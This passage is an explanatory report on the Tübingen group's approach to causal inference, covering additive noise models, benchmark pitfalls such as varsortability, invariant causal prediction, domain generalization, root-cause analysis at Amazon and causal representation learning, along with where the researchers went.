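# How researchers from the Empirical Inference department in Tübingen spread its approach to causality

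## What is the Tübingen approach to causality, and where did its researchers go?

The Tübingen approach to causality is a set of methods and assumptions for learning about cause and effect from data. It comes from the Empirical Inference department that Bernhard Schölkopf leads at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. Ordinary machine learning finds patterns that help predict one quantity from another. Schölkopf and his colleagues also wanted to know which quantity causes the other, because a pattern can fail when somebody acts on the system or its surroundings change. Many of these researchers have since left, and some now lead their own groups. They can be called the "Tübingen school" because they share teachers, co-authors and ideas, but no organisation has that name.

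### How the group came together

The causality work began in Karlsruhe, where Dominik Janzing started a project on causal inference in 2003 with a student, Xiaohai Sun. Janzing had studied physics, held a doctorate in mathematics, and was working on quantum thermodynamics and complexity at the time. According to Janzing, the project grew into a joint one with the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, which housed Schölkopf's department until the department became part of the Institute for Intelligent Systems in 2011. Janzing moved to Tübingen as a senior scientist in 2007, and he and Schölkopf founded the causal inference group. He brought ideas from physics to the work. He thinks of information as physical, and he looks for traces of causal direction in the complexity of probability distributions.

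The group's web page, *Causal inference at the Max-Planck-Institute for Intelligent Systems Tübingen*, lists papers from 2008 to 2018. Many of them are about how to tell which of two quantities is the cause, using only measurements of the two. Jonas Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf summed up this work in the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017), which covers the two-variable case at length before larger systems. The book won the Causality in Statistics Education Award in 2018, according to Janzing.

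Much of the Tübingen approach builds on work done elsewhere. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, had developed the graphical models in which arrows run from causes to effects. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf names Pearl first among those who shaped his understanding of the subject. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour at Carnegie Mellon University had shown how to recover part of such a graph by testing which variables become independent once others are held fixed. In 2006, Shohei Shimizu, Patrik Hoyer and their colleagues found that the direction of a linear relation can be inferred from data when the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped). Hoyer was then first author of the 2008 paper that extended the idea to nonlinear relations, written with Janzing, Joris Mooij, Peters and Schölkopf. The statisticians Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen linked the group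 to Zürich. Bühlmann supervised Peters's doctorate together with Schölkopf and Janzing, according to the University of Copenhagen's notice *Jonas Peters, associate professor in Statistics*, and Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen later developed a statistical method based on invariance.

### Equations that stay put

The basic object in all this work is Pearl's structural causal model, a set of equations with one equation per variable. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and a noise term:

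Xᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Nᵢ)

The noise Nᵢ stands for everything the model leaves out, and the noise terms are independent of one another. In a model of weather stations, for example, one equation gives a station's altitude, and a second gives its mean temperature as a function of altitude plus local influences. An intervention changes one variable or its equation from outside and leaves the other equations as they were. If somebody carries the station up a mountain, the temperature equation still applies and gives a colder reading. If somebody puts a heater beside the thermometer, the altitude stays the same. A purely statistical model of the same data cannot express that difference.

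Each equation, or the conditional distribution that goes with it, is a mechanism. The Tübingen group's signature assumption is that causal mechanisms are independent. Knowing one mechanism in a system gives no information about the others, and one can change while the rest stay fixed. For two variables, *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the distribution of the effect given the cause, P(E|C), contains no information about the distribution of the cause, P(C). The paper credits an earlier idea of Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx. Its example is the splicing of genetic sequences, where the basic machinery may be much the same across species although the sequences differ.

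The assumption helps distinguish cause from effect because it normally fails in the reverse direction. A joint distribution can always be written backwards, as the distribution of the effect times that of the cause given the effect, but both of those parts then depend on the true mechanism and the distribution of the true cause. In a flatter country, the stations' altitudes have a different distribution, which changes how high a station with a mean temperature of eight degrees is likely to be, but the physics that turns altitude into temperature is roughly the same. This is still an assumption about the world, and it can fail, for example when an engineer tunes a machine to the inputs it will receive.

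### Which of two variables is the cause?

Correlation can't distinguish cause from effect because it is symmetric, as is any measure of how much information X and Y share. More elaborate statistics don't solve the problem by themselves. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014; journal version 2016) gives a construction that shows why. The construction replaces each value of Y with its rank among the cases that have the same X, written as a number between 0 and 1. This rank is independent of X, and X and the rank together determine Y. So for continuous data, Y can always be written as a function of X and independent noise. The same construction works with X and Y swapped, so both directions fit every such dataset unless the functions are restricted in some way.

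The additive noise model supplies a restriction. It requires

Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X.

The noise may shift Y up or down, but its spread and shape must be the same at every value of X. A relation that meets this condition from X to Y generally will not meet it from Y to X.

For example, let X be 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance, let N be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Y = X + N. Y is then X or X + 1 with equal chance, whatever X is. In the other direction, X must be 0 if Y = 0, is 0 or 1 with equal chance if Y = 1, is 1 or 2 with equal chance if Y = 2, and must be 2 if Y = 3. If we write X = g(Y) + M, the noise M therefore has one possible value when Y is 0 or 3 and two when Y is 1 or 2. Changing g shifts the values of M but not how many there are, so M depends on Y for every choice of g, and a model with independent noise fits only in the direction X→Y.

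If g is the average of X at each value of Y, the backward noise averages zero at every Y and is therefore uncorrelated with Y. Its spread still depends on Y, so a test for direction has to detect every kind of dependence.

The method fails when f is a straight line and both X and N are Gaussian, because the model then fits equally well in both directions. For example, if Y = X + N and X and N each have variance 1, the backward model is X = Y/2 + M, where M has variance 1/2. M is uncorrelated with Y, which for jointly Gaussian variables means that it is also independent of Y. There are other exceptions, but they need special combinations of function and distribution. The example above also uses a straight line, but the method works there because the noise is not Gaussian.

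With more variables, the older methods of Spirtes and Glymour find the direction of some arrows but often not others, because the chains A→B→C and A←B←C imply the same independences. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) proves that additive noise generically determines every arrow. The proof assumes that there are no feedback loops and no hidden common causes, and the second is a strong assumption in practice.

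### The test on real pairs

To test whether these methods work on real data, Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine and economics. They believed they knew which variable in each pair was the cause, for example that altitude affects temperature. They used the 95 pairs in which both variables were single numbers, and gave every dataset the same total weight so that four near-identical measurements of the same shellfish would not count four times.

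The procedure fits a curve that predicts Y from X and computes the residuals, the part of Y that the curve fails to explain. It then measures how strongly the residuals depend on X, repeats these steps with X and Y exchanged, and chooses the direction in which the dependence is weaker. They measured this dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel method that can detect any form of dependence. They also proved that a version of this procedure finds the right direction as data accumulate, if an additive noise model fits in exactly one direction.

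On the real pairs, the original additive noise method got 63% right, plus or minus 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. Additive noise methods of this type scored between 63% and 85% across the real and simulated data, even though the simulations were designed to violate their assumptions. Information-geometric causal inference, a rival family from the same group, compares the shape of the cause's distribution with the slope of the function. It did worse than its earlier results suggested, having scored around 80% on a smaller collection. For two of its original versions, adding noise with a standard deviation of one billionth reduced the accuracy to chance.

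The researchers had compared 37 methods, and with that many, one will look good by luck. After correcting for this, they estimated that an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to count as significant, and they had the equivalent of 37. They concluded that the benchmark was too small to support a significant conclusion about any method, and that collecting more pairs mattered more than inventing more algorithms. That seems right. The result makes it plausible that real data contain evidence of causal direction, but it doesn't justify trusting a method's output for a single pair.

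The collection later grew to 108 pairs and is still in use. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) tuned an artificial dataset until nine methods scored on it much as they do on the Tübingen pairs. Language models, which work from the names of the variables, do far better than any of the statistical methods. GPT-4 scored 96% in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024). *Causal Parrots* (2023) objects that high scores of this kind do not show causal inference, and repeats the collectors' warning that some of the "true" directions may be wrong.

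### A shortcut in the simulations

Since real data with known causes are scarce, most researchers test their methods on simulated data. In 2021 Sebastian Weichwald, who had trained in Tübingen, helped expose a weakness in this practice. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) pointed out that in the usual simulations the variance of the variables tends to grow from causes to effects. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.) If B = wA + N, then B's variance is w² times A's variance, plus the variance of the noise N. Simulators commonly draw w at random between 0.5 and 2, in either sign, so in two thirds of cases w² exceeds 1 and B must vary more than A, and this growth compounds along a chain of variables.

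They measured this pattern by the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, which they called varsortability. It is 0.5 if variance carries no information about causal order and 1 if sorting by variance gives a perfect causal order. In their linear simulations it averaged above 0.94. They then wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on its predecessors. The program matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent methods that search for the graph by continuous optimisation. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse. On real measurements of signalling proteins, varsortability was 0.57, close to chance, and none of the methods had the advantage it had shown in simulation.

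Rescaling matters because units are arbitrary, and a method is not much use if its answer about cause and effect changes when somebody switches from metres to yards. The residual test on the Tübingen pairs does not have this flaw, since Mooij and colleagues standardised all their variables first. A related puzzle with these pairs is that one of the better variants of the information-geometric method essentially compares each variable's standard deviation with its range, and nobody had a good explanation for why that should reveal the cause.

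Standardising only partly solves the problem. In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) found a second pattern that remains after standardising or any other change of units. It involves R², the fraction of a variable's variance that the other variables can explain. When variance builds up along a causal chain while the noise added at each step stays about the same size, R² tends to rise along the chain too. Sorting variables by R² can match established methods.

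Several groups then tried to remove these sorting patterns from simulations. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) does so by rescaling each variable during the simulation, before it feeds into its effects. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) reduces the R² pattern with a different method. It is unclear whether real systems have such patterns: *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites measurements of river flow and of a laboratory device that lie at opposite extremes. In the time-series benchmark of *Composable Causality* (2026), varsortability on raw data still averages 0.93. Sorting by variance there earns an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1, against 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, a relative of NOTEARS. The F1 score penalises both missed and invented links. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) adds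 another sortable pattern, which ranges from 0.50 to 0.96 in graphs from real applications.

Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) have since asked, in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, why rising variance should be treated as an artifact to remove when other untestable assumptions, such as equal noise variances, are accepted as legitimate theory. They also point out that the 2024 fix restricts the strengths of the links to a region where some real links are hard to detect. "Eliminating one artifact installs another", they write, and they conjecture that no benchmark can avoid this.

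One of their experiments shows that the choice of graph can determine which algorithm does better. On random graphs with 50 variables, FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM, a descendant of Shimizu and Hoyer's method, even though FLOP cannot in principle orient every arrow and the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. Random graphs of that kind leave few arrows ambiguous to FLOP. On simple chains, where every arrow is ambiguous to FLOP, DirectLiNGAM did better. A simulation score is therefore evidence about a method under that simulation's settings, and readers should want to see those settings varied until the method fails.

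### Why direction matters for prediction

Schölkopf and colleagues argued that cause and effect matter even to somebody who only wants good predictions. They called prediction causal learning when the input is the cause and the target is the effect, and anticausal learning when the input is the effect and the target is the cause. Anticausal learning is common. In recognising handwritten digits, for example, the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the computer has to infer the intention from the image.

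They predicted when unlabelled data would help in semi-supervised learning, where a program has a few labelled examples and many inputs without labels. The extra inputs improve the estimate of how inputs are distributed. In causal learning, the inputs are the cause, and by independence of mechanisms their distribution contains no information about the rule that produces the effect, so unlabelled data should be useless. In anticausal learning, the inputs are the effect, and their distribution is related to the rule for predicting the cause, so unlabelled data may help.

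The earlier example with Y = X + N shows the difference. Suppose X can no longer be 2, only 0 or 1. The rule for predicting Y from X stays the same, since Y is still equally likely to be X or X + 1. But the rule for predicting X from Y changes, because Y = 2 used to mean that X was 1 or 2 and now means that X is 1. Someone who sees only unlabelled values of Y gets a hint of this change, because 3 no longer occurs. Someone who sees only unlabelled values of X learns that 2 no longer occurs, but nothing new about how X produces Y.

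The 2012 paper sorted datasets from three published studies by causal direction and looked at where unlabelled data had helped, without running new experiments. Among 26 classification datasets, unlabelled data did not significantly reduce errors in the three causal ones but did help in several of the others. The contrast was clearest in regression, where error fell in all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) but there was usually little gain in nine causal datasets (p = 0.65).

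These numbers fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence. With seven datasets, the two-sided version of this test cannot give a p-value below 0.0156, and finding no effect in nine datasets does not prove that there is none. The researchers also used their own judgement to sort the datasets into causal and anticausal, although they sorted the regression data before the analysis. They called the analysis preliminary. Schölkopf's later review *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results in natural language processing.

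The same reasoning applies to distribution shift. If only the distribution of the cause changes, the rule from cause to effect should carry over to the new data, but the rule from effect to cause generally will not. A fitted model may still need adjusting, because a simple curve that fits well where the old inputs were common can fit badly where the new ones are. According to Schölkopf, the paper began with the intuition that causal mechanisms should be invariant and the observation that many classifiers were solving anticausal problems. In July 2022 the paper received an honorable mention for the Test of Time award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

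### Where the researchers went

The people behind the label had different ties to Tübingen. Janzing was senior staff and Mooij a postdoctoral researcher. Peters was a doctoral student in both Tübingen and Zürich, led the Tübingen causality group for a time, and moved to Copenhagen in 2016, where he became a full professor in 2019, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Jonas Peters, Professor of Statistics*. By January 2026, when he gave the talk *Hidden Confounding* in Cambridge, he was back at ETH Zürich. Niki Kilbertus took his doctorate in a joint programme of Cambridge and Tübingen, as Helmholtz Munich's profile *Dr. Prof. Niki Kilbertus* notes, and Julius von Kügelgen did the same. Francesco Locatello trained only partly in Tübingen; his doctorate is from ETH Zürich, with Schölkopf as one of his supervisors.

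Amazon, which has a research site in Tübingen, employed several of them. In 2022 Janzing was a principal research scientist in its cloud division, and Schölkopf held the title of vice president alongside his academic work, according to Amazon Science's *ICML* (2022).

The year beside each post in the table is the latest in which the researcher is reasonably certain to have held it. The entries from 2024 and 2025 may now be out of date, especially the one for von Kügelgen, whose position was temporary.

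| Person | Role in Tübingen | Latest known post | Main line of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominik Janzing | Senior scientist, co-founder of the causality group | Amazon, Tübingen (2025) | Foundations of causal inference, root-cause analysis |
| Joris Mooij | Postdoctoral researcher | Professor of mathematical statistics, University of Amsterdam (2026) | Causal modelling and discovery, systems with feedback |
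| Jonas Peters | Doctoral student, shared with ETH Zürich; later head of the causality group | Professor, ETH Zürich (2026) | Invariance, causal discovery, hidden common causes |
| Krikamol Muandet | Doctoral student, later group leader | CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, Saarbrücken (2025) | Kernel methods, learning under distribution shift |
| Zhijing Jin | Doctoral student, also based at ETH Zürich | Assistant professor, University of Toronto (2025) | Causal reasoning in language models |
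| Niki Kilbertus | Doctoral student, Cambridge-Tübingen programme | Professor, Technical University of Munich; group leader, Helmholtz AI (2025) | Fairness, causality in dynamical systems |
| Julius von Kügelgen | Doctoral student, Cambridge-Tübingen programme | Postdoctoral researcher with Peters, ETH Zürich (2024) | Causal representation learning, algorithmic recourse |
| Sebastian Weichwald | Doctoral student, joint programme with ETH Zürich | Department of Mathematical Sciences, University of Copenhagen (2026) | Assumptions and benchmarks in causal discovery |
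| Francesco Locatello | Part of his training; doctorate at ETH Zürich, co-supervised by Schölkopf | Institute of Science and Technology Austria (2025) | Causal representation learning |

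## What did the approach become in statistics and at Amazon?

Jonas Peters and Dominik Janzing both kept the assumption that one mechanism can change while the rest stay fixed. Peters uses it to find the equation that stays the same when conditions change, while Janzing, at Amazon, uses it to find the mechanism that has just broken.

### Invariant causal prediction

After his doctorate, Peters was a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zürich until 2015, according to the University of Copenhagen, and in those years he developed invariant causal prediction with Bühlmann and Meinshausen. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with a target Y, a list of variables that might cause it, and data from at least two environments. Since Y's own equation stays the same unless somebody interferes with Y itself, its direct causes should predict it in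 the same way in every environment, which other sets of variables often fail to do. The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty one, test whether one regression of Y on that subset, with the same leftover noise, fits all the environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that all the passing subsets share.

For example, let X₁ be a cause of Y and X₂ an effect of it:

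Y = X₁ + N and X₂ = Y + M

N has variance 1 in every environment. X₁ and M have variance 1 in environment A, and variances 3 and 4 respectively in environment B. In the table, "error" is the variance of Y that the best linear rule leaves unexplained.

| Predictors | Best rule in A | Best rule in B | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | ⅔ X₂ | ½ X₂ | 0.67 | 2 |
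| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ | 0.8 X₁ + 0.2 X₂ | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only {X₁} has the same rule and the same error in both environments, so the procedure returns X₁, which is the cause. A rule refitted in each environment would predict better with both variables than with X₁ alone.

If {X₁} and {X₁, X₃} had both passed, the procedure would still have returned X₁, the only variable in both sets. If {X₁} and {X₂} had both passed, it would have returned no causes, because the two sets share no variables.

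This caution makes the guarantee possible. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every variable in the answer is a direct cause of Y. This is because the true set of causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, the intersection of the passing sets can't contain anything outside it.

The guarantee holds only if no environment changes Y's own equation and, in the basic version, no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. The standard tests also assume linear relations, although the paper outlines nonlinear versions. But researchers don't need to know which variables changed between environments, or how. With only one environment, the procedure normally identifies no causes, and adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes it can identify in principle. The number of subsets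 to test doubles with each additional candidate cause, so long lists of candidates need screening first.

In one application, Peters and his colleagues used records of 4,739 American high-school pupils to look for causes of getting a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments by whether the nearest four-year college was more or less than ten miles away. Of 8,192 possible sets of variables, 1,565 passed the test. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had effects whose 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. Both are plausible causes, but nobody knows the true causes.

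A stricter check used a yeast dataset with the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Peters and colleagues held back the deletions whose effects they wanted to predict, and treated the normal samples and the remaining deletions as two environments. They counted a predicted cause as correct if deleting that gene pushed the target gene's activity into the highest or lowest 1% of its normal range. Six of their eight predictions were correct, whereas a random guess is correct 9.2% of the time. The rival methods got one or two of their top eight right.

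Eight predictions are very few for a dataset of this size. A looser requirement on how well the models fit gave 21 predictions, of which nine were right, still far above chance. In simulations, the method also kept its false selections to the promised 5%, while each of the other methods reached 40% or more in some settings. But Shimizu's method for non-Gaussian data was best at finding the exact set of causes in 54 of 100 settings, against 23 for invariant prediction. I think these results support using invariant prediction when a false cause would do serious harm and a missed one is tolerable.

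Statisticians welcomed the idea. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) praised its use of invariance but noted that causal discovery is hard to check on the problem at hand, so an analyst does not know whether to trust the output. Peters continued this work in Copenhagen, where a 2017 fellowship paid for a project on adapting to changing environments.

### From finding causes to predicting in new places

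Machine learning researchers had their own reason to look for invariance: a model trained on data from three hospitals may have to work in a fourth, from which no data exist yet. This problem is called domain generalization, where a domain is roughly what this report calls an environment. Krikamol Muandet, David Balduzzi and Schölkopf, working in Tübingen, addressed it in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013). They distinguished it from transfer learning, in which some knowledge of the new task is available during training.

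Their kernel method transforms the inputs to make the input distributions as similar as possible across the training environments while preserving the relation between inputs and target, according to *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021). Peters used a different kind of invariance. In the example above, the distribution of X₁ changes between A and B but its relation to Y does not, so a method that only matched input distributions would penalize X₁, the true cause.

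*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) brought the causal kind of invariance to neural networks. One of its authors was David Lopez-Paz, an alumnus of the Tübingen group. Testing subsets of variables is not much use for images, because no individual pixel causes the label. The network instead has to learn a representation Φ, a set of features computed from the raw input, along with a final step w that turns the features into a prediction. The training problem is

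minimise the total error of w(Φ(X)) over all environments, subject to w being the best final step for Φ in each environment separately.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) calls the result an invariant predictor. In the example, a representation that keeps only X₁ qualifies, because the best final step is to multiply by 1 in both environments. A representation that keeps only X₂ does not, because the best multiplier is ⅔ in environment A and ½ in environment B.

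### Does invariance improve predictions?

Lopez-Paz also helped produce the best-known evidence against such methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which he wrote with Ishaan Gulrajani, introduced a test suite called DomainBed and compared nine algorithms on seven datasets. They found that ordinary training on the pooled data, if carefully tuned, did as well as the best specialised methods.

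Later results on the same suite agree. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports average accuracy on five of the image collections, with each environment held out in turn for testing. Ordinary training scored 63.3% and invariant risk minimization 61.6%. Most of that gap comes from one collection, DomainNet, where the scores were 40.9% and 33.9%. On the other four, the two methods scored nearly the same, with invariant risk minimization slightly ahead on two. So invariant risk minimization usually does little harm, but there is no sign of the improvement its theory gives reason to hope for.

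Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues give the most recent assessment in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026). They write that plain training frequently beats invariance-based methods on realistic benchmarks because the available environments usually aren't enough to identify the invariant variables, and even when they are, those variables may predict the target only weakly. They cite, among other work, a 2024 paper by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, from Schölkopf's institute, on whether causal predictors transfer better to new domains.

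Defenders of invariance reply that it was meant to protect against the worst case, and that benchmarks mostly measure the average. The example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose somebody learns the two-variable rule in environment A, 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂, and uses it elsewhere without refitting. Its error is (1 + Var(M))/4, while the error of the causal rule is always 1, so the two-variable rule is more accurate when Var(M) is below 3. In environment B, where Var(M) is 4, its error is 1.25, slightly higher than that of the causal rule. If Var(M) rises to 100, its error is about 25. A rule that uses all the variables will therefore do better on a benchmark whose environments differ only moderately, and it may be the right choice if future changes are also moderate.

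The evidence on worst cases is mixed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) presents a causally motivated method that was only competitive on average across real datasets but beat all the baselines in the worst environment, as the reply predicts. But *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) shows that aiming for invariance does not guarantee that a network will achieve it, even in the situation the idea was made for. In a test with environments labelled +90%, +80% and −90%, apparently for a correlation that reverses in the third, ordinary training scored 21.1, invariant risk minimization 21.5, and the paper's own method 59.9.

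Kostin and colleagues study a more practical case, in which a few labelled examples from the new environment are available. They consider, for instance, predicting skin cancer in a new group of patients. A predictor that uses only the known causes is safe. Adding a symptom improves it, but only if the link between disease and symptom is the same in the new group as in the original one, which nobody knows in advance. The labelled examples from the new group can show which predictor to use.

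They prove, for linear regression, that this works when the candidates' errors in the new environment differ by enough, and that no algorithm can do it reliably when the difference is too small. The number of new examples needed is inversely proportional to the difference. Large changes in the underlying mechanisms produce large differences, and causal knowledge helps in those cases. I find this more useful than the general claim that causal models are robust, because practitioners can learn from it what to estimate before choosing a candidate.

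### Finding the broken mechanism

At Amazon, Janzing and his colleagues turned to finding the cause of a change that has already happened. For example, when a website slows down and dozens of measurements look abnormal at once, an engineer has to find out where the fault began.

The most abnormal measurement may not be the root cause of an anomaly. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*. Let Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If somebody sets X to 2 and N happens to be 1, Y is 3. Y is then about 2.1 standard deviations from its mean and X only 2, so Y looks like the bigger outlier. But most of Y's deviation came from X, and Y's own noise, N, was unremarkable.

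The full method is in Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*. It starts with a score for how unusual a value x is:

S(x) = −log P(a value at least as extreme as x)

A one-in-a-thousand event scores 6.9 with natural logarithms, whether the measurement is in milliseconds or dollars. The method then needs the causal graph and the equation for each variable to work out the noise value behind each observation.

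In an equation such as Y = f(X, N), the researchers treat the value of the noise term N as determining which function maps X to Y. Drawing the noise at random from its usual distribution therefore replaces the mechanism that operated during the incident with the normal one. For each variable, they calculate how much less likely the outlier becomes when that variable's mechanism returns to normal.

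Suppose a web page takes 210 ms to load. Its database took 200 ms instead of the usual 20, and the page's own step took the usual 10. Normally, the database takes 200 ms or more in one request in a thousand, and the page takes 210 ms or more equally rarely. If both noise values stay as observed, a load time of at least 210 ms is certain. If only the page's own step varies as it normally does, the probability is still about one half, since the step takes 10 ms or more about half the time. If the database varies as it normally does, the probability falls to about one in a thousand.

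The division of blame depends on the order of these replacements. Resetting the page's step first gives it log 2, or 0.7, and leaves 6.2 for the database. Resetting the database first gives it the full 6.9 and leaves nothing for the page's step. The method averages over all possible orders, a rule from cooperative game theory known as the Shapley value. This splits the page's outlier score of 6.9 into 6.6 for the database, about 95% of the blame, and 0.3 for the page's step.

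Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated causal graphs, with one to five injected faults in each test case. It ranked the true causes better than sorting variables by how abnormal they are. Its advantage shrank as the researchers deleted arrows from the graph it was given, but even with 40% missing it did no worse than sorting. They warn against generalising from this result, because badly wrong equations could do more damage than missing arrows.

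They also applied it to four days of extreme flow on an English river in March 2019. The method attributed the peaks almost entirely to the three measuring stations upstream. That is sensible, but it was not a hard test, because the model already assumed that the flow downstream equals the flow upstream plus local inflow.

*Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) objects that the method assumes the fault does not lie in the connections between variables. The Amazon team answers that a broken equation shows up as an improbable noise value at the variable it determines. The method can therefore identify the right variable, but not which of its incoming connections has failed.

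### Into software, and with less knowledge

Amazon released the code in DoWhy, a free Python library for causal inference, and set up an organisation called PyWhy with Microsoft to maintain it. According to AWS's *Amazon contributes novel causal machine learning algorithms to DoWhy Python library*, teams from Supply Chain to Amazon Web Services had used the algorithms internally. The library also includes a related method from Amazon Science for finding the causes of lasting changes, such as a fall in a retailer's stock that might be due to higher demand, a supply shortage or a bad forecast.

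Some of the researchers have since moved from causality to other work. Kailash Budhathoki, first author of the 2022 paper, now leads a team that makes large AI models, including language models, run faster and more cheaply on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to Budhathoki's web page.

Janzing's recent work tries to remove the method's most demanding requirement, a complete causal graph of the system with an equation for every variable. Few companies have even the graph. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that an outlier rarely causes a much stronger one. The chance that an outlier produces another whose outlier score is higher by d is at most about e⁻ᵈ, so a sharp rise in score from cause to effect suggests a new fault.

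Their first algorithm, Smooth Traversal, needs the graph but not the equations. It picks the variable whose score exceeds that of its highest-scoring direct cause by the most. In the web page example, the database and the page both score 6.9. The database has no measured cause, so its full score counts, while the page scores no higher than the database, so the algorithm picks the database. The second algorithm, Score Ordering, needs no graph and returns a shortlist of the highest-scoring variables, which here would include both.

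The guarantees assume a single fault and a graph in which at most one path connects any two variables, ignoring the arrows' directions. In simulations without that restriction on the graph, Smooth Traversal was among the best methods, and Score Ordering was weaker. On data from two cloud applications, Score Ordering often did well, but older methods beat both algorithms in some settings.

*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) presents a method that needs no graph, allows feedback loops, and works from a single abnormal observation, provided that the relations are linear and the disturbance is strong. The method uses normal data to remove from each variable what the other variables can account for. In theory, only the faulty variable and its direct causes then stand out. The method discards any of these whose original values were normal. If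 there is one fault and no loop, only the faulty variable remains.

The simpler version is also much faster. With 100 simulated variables, it took 1.6 seconds on average, while the closest earlier method took more than three hours and was less accurate.

Schkoda and Janzing tested their method on PetShop, a simulated pet adoption service with injected faults, and RCAEval, a benchmark that includes an online shop and a train-booking system with 64 services. On RCAEval, it outperformed 18 of the 21 methods in an earlier comparison. But on most of the cloud data, it ranked the true cause about as well as methods that merely sort variables by abnormality, so it makes sense for engineers to try those simpler methods first on cloud services. Schkoda and Janzing's method had a clear advantage over them on gene measurements from 57 patients with inherited diseases.

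## Can causal variables be learned from raw data?

Peters's and Janzing's methods start from variables that somebody has already named and measured, such as a pupil's test score or a database's response time. A photograph's pixels depend on things like the position of a lamp, but the file doesn't record that position. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues pointed out that most work on causality takes the causal variables as given. They called the task of finding these variables in low-level data causal representation learning.

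The setting is

X = g(Z).

X is the raw data, such as pixels or the activity of thousands of genes. Z is a much shorter list of hidden causal variables, which follow a structural causal model, and g is the mixing function that turns Z into X. Researchers observe only X and try to recover Z and its causal graph.

Some ambiguity is harmless. An image does not determine the order of the hidden variables or their units, because g can absorb any change of units. Recovering Z "up to order and rescaling" therefore means that each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true variable, and that the learned graph is the true graph with its variables relabelled. The rescaling may be nonlinear, such as taking a logarithm. But a learned variable that mixes a lamp's brightness with its position does not count, since nobody could use it to reason about changing one without the other.

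### Why more images are not enough

Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

A = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and B = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2.

A and B each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent, so the pair (A, B) has the same distribution as (Z₁, Z₂). A mixing function that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same images from A and B as g does from Z₁ and Z₂. It is therefore impossible to tell from the images alone, however many there are, which pair produced them, even though raising Z₁ by 1 changes both A and B by about 0.71.

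If g is linear and the variables are independent and not Gaussian, a classical method called independent component analysis can still recover them. This no longer works if g is unrestricted. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible transformations keep the joint distribution the same while making every new variable depend on every old one. Unlabelled data therefore can't identify the variables unless researchers make assumptions about both the model and the data.

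Real images might still have helpful structure that the theorem does not account for, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained 12,600 models, using every combination of six methods, six settings for each method, seven image collections and 50 random starting points. All six methods were variational autoencoders, networks that here compressed each image into ten numbers and reconstructed the image from them. Each method added a penalty meant to give every number its own meaning. The collections contained simple images, such as drawn shapes and toy cars, for which the true factors were known.

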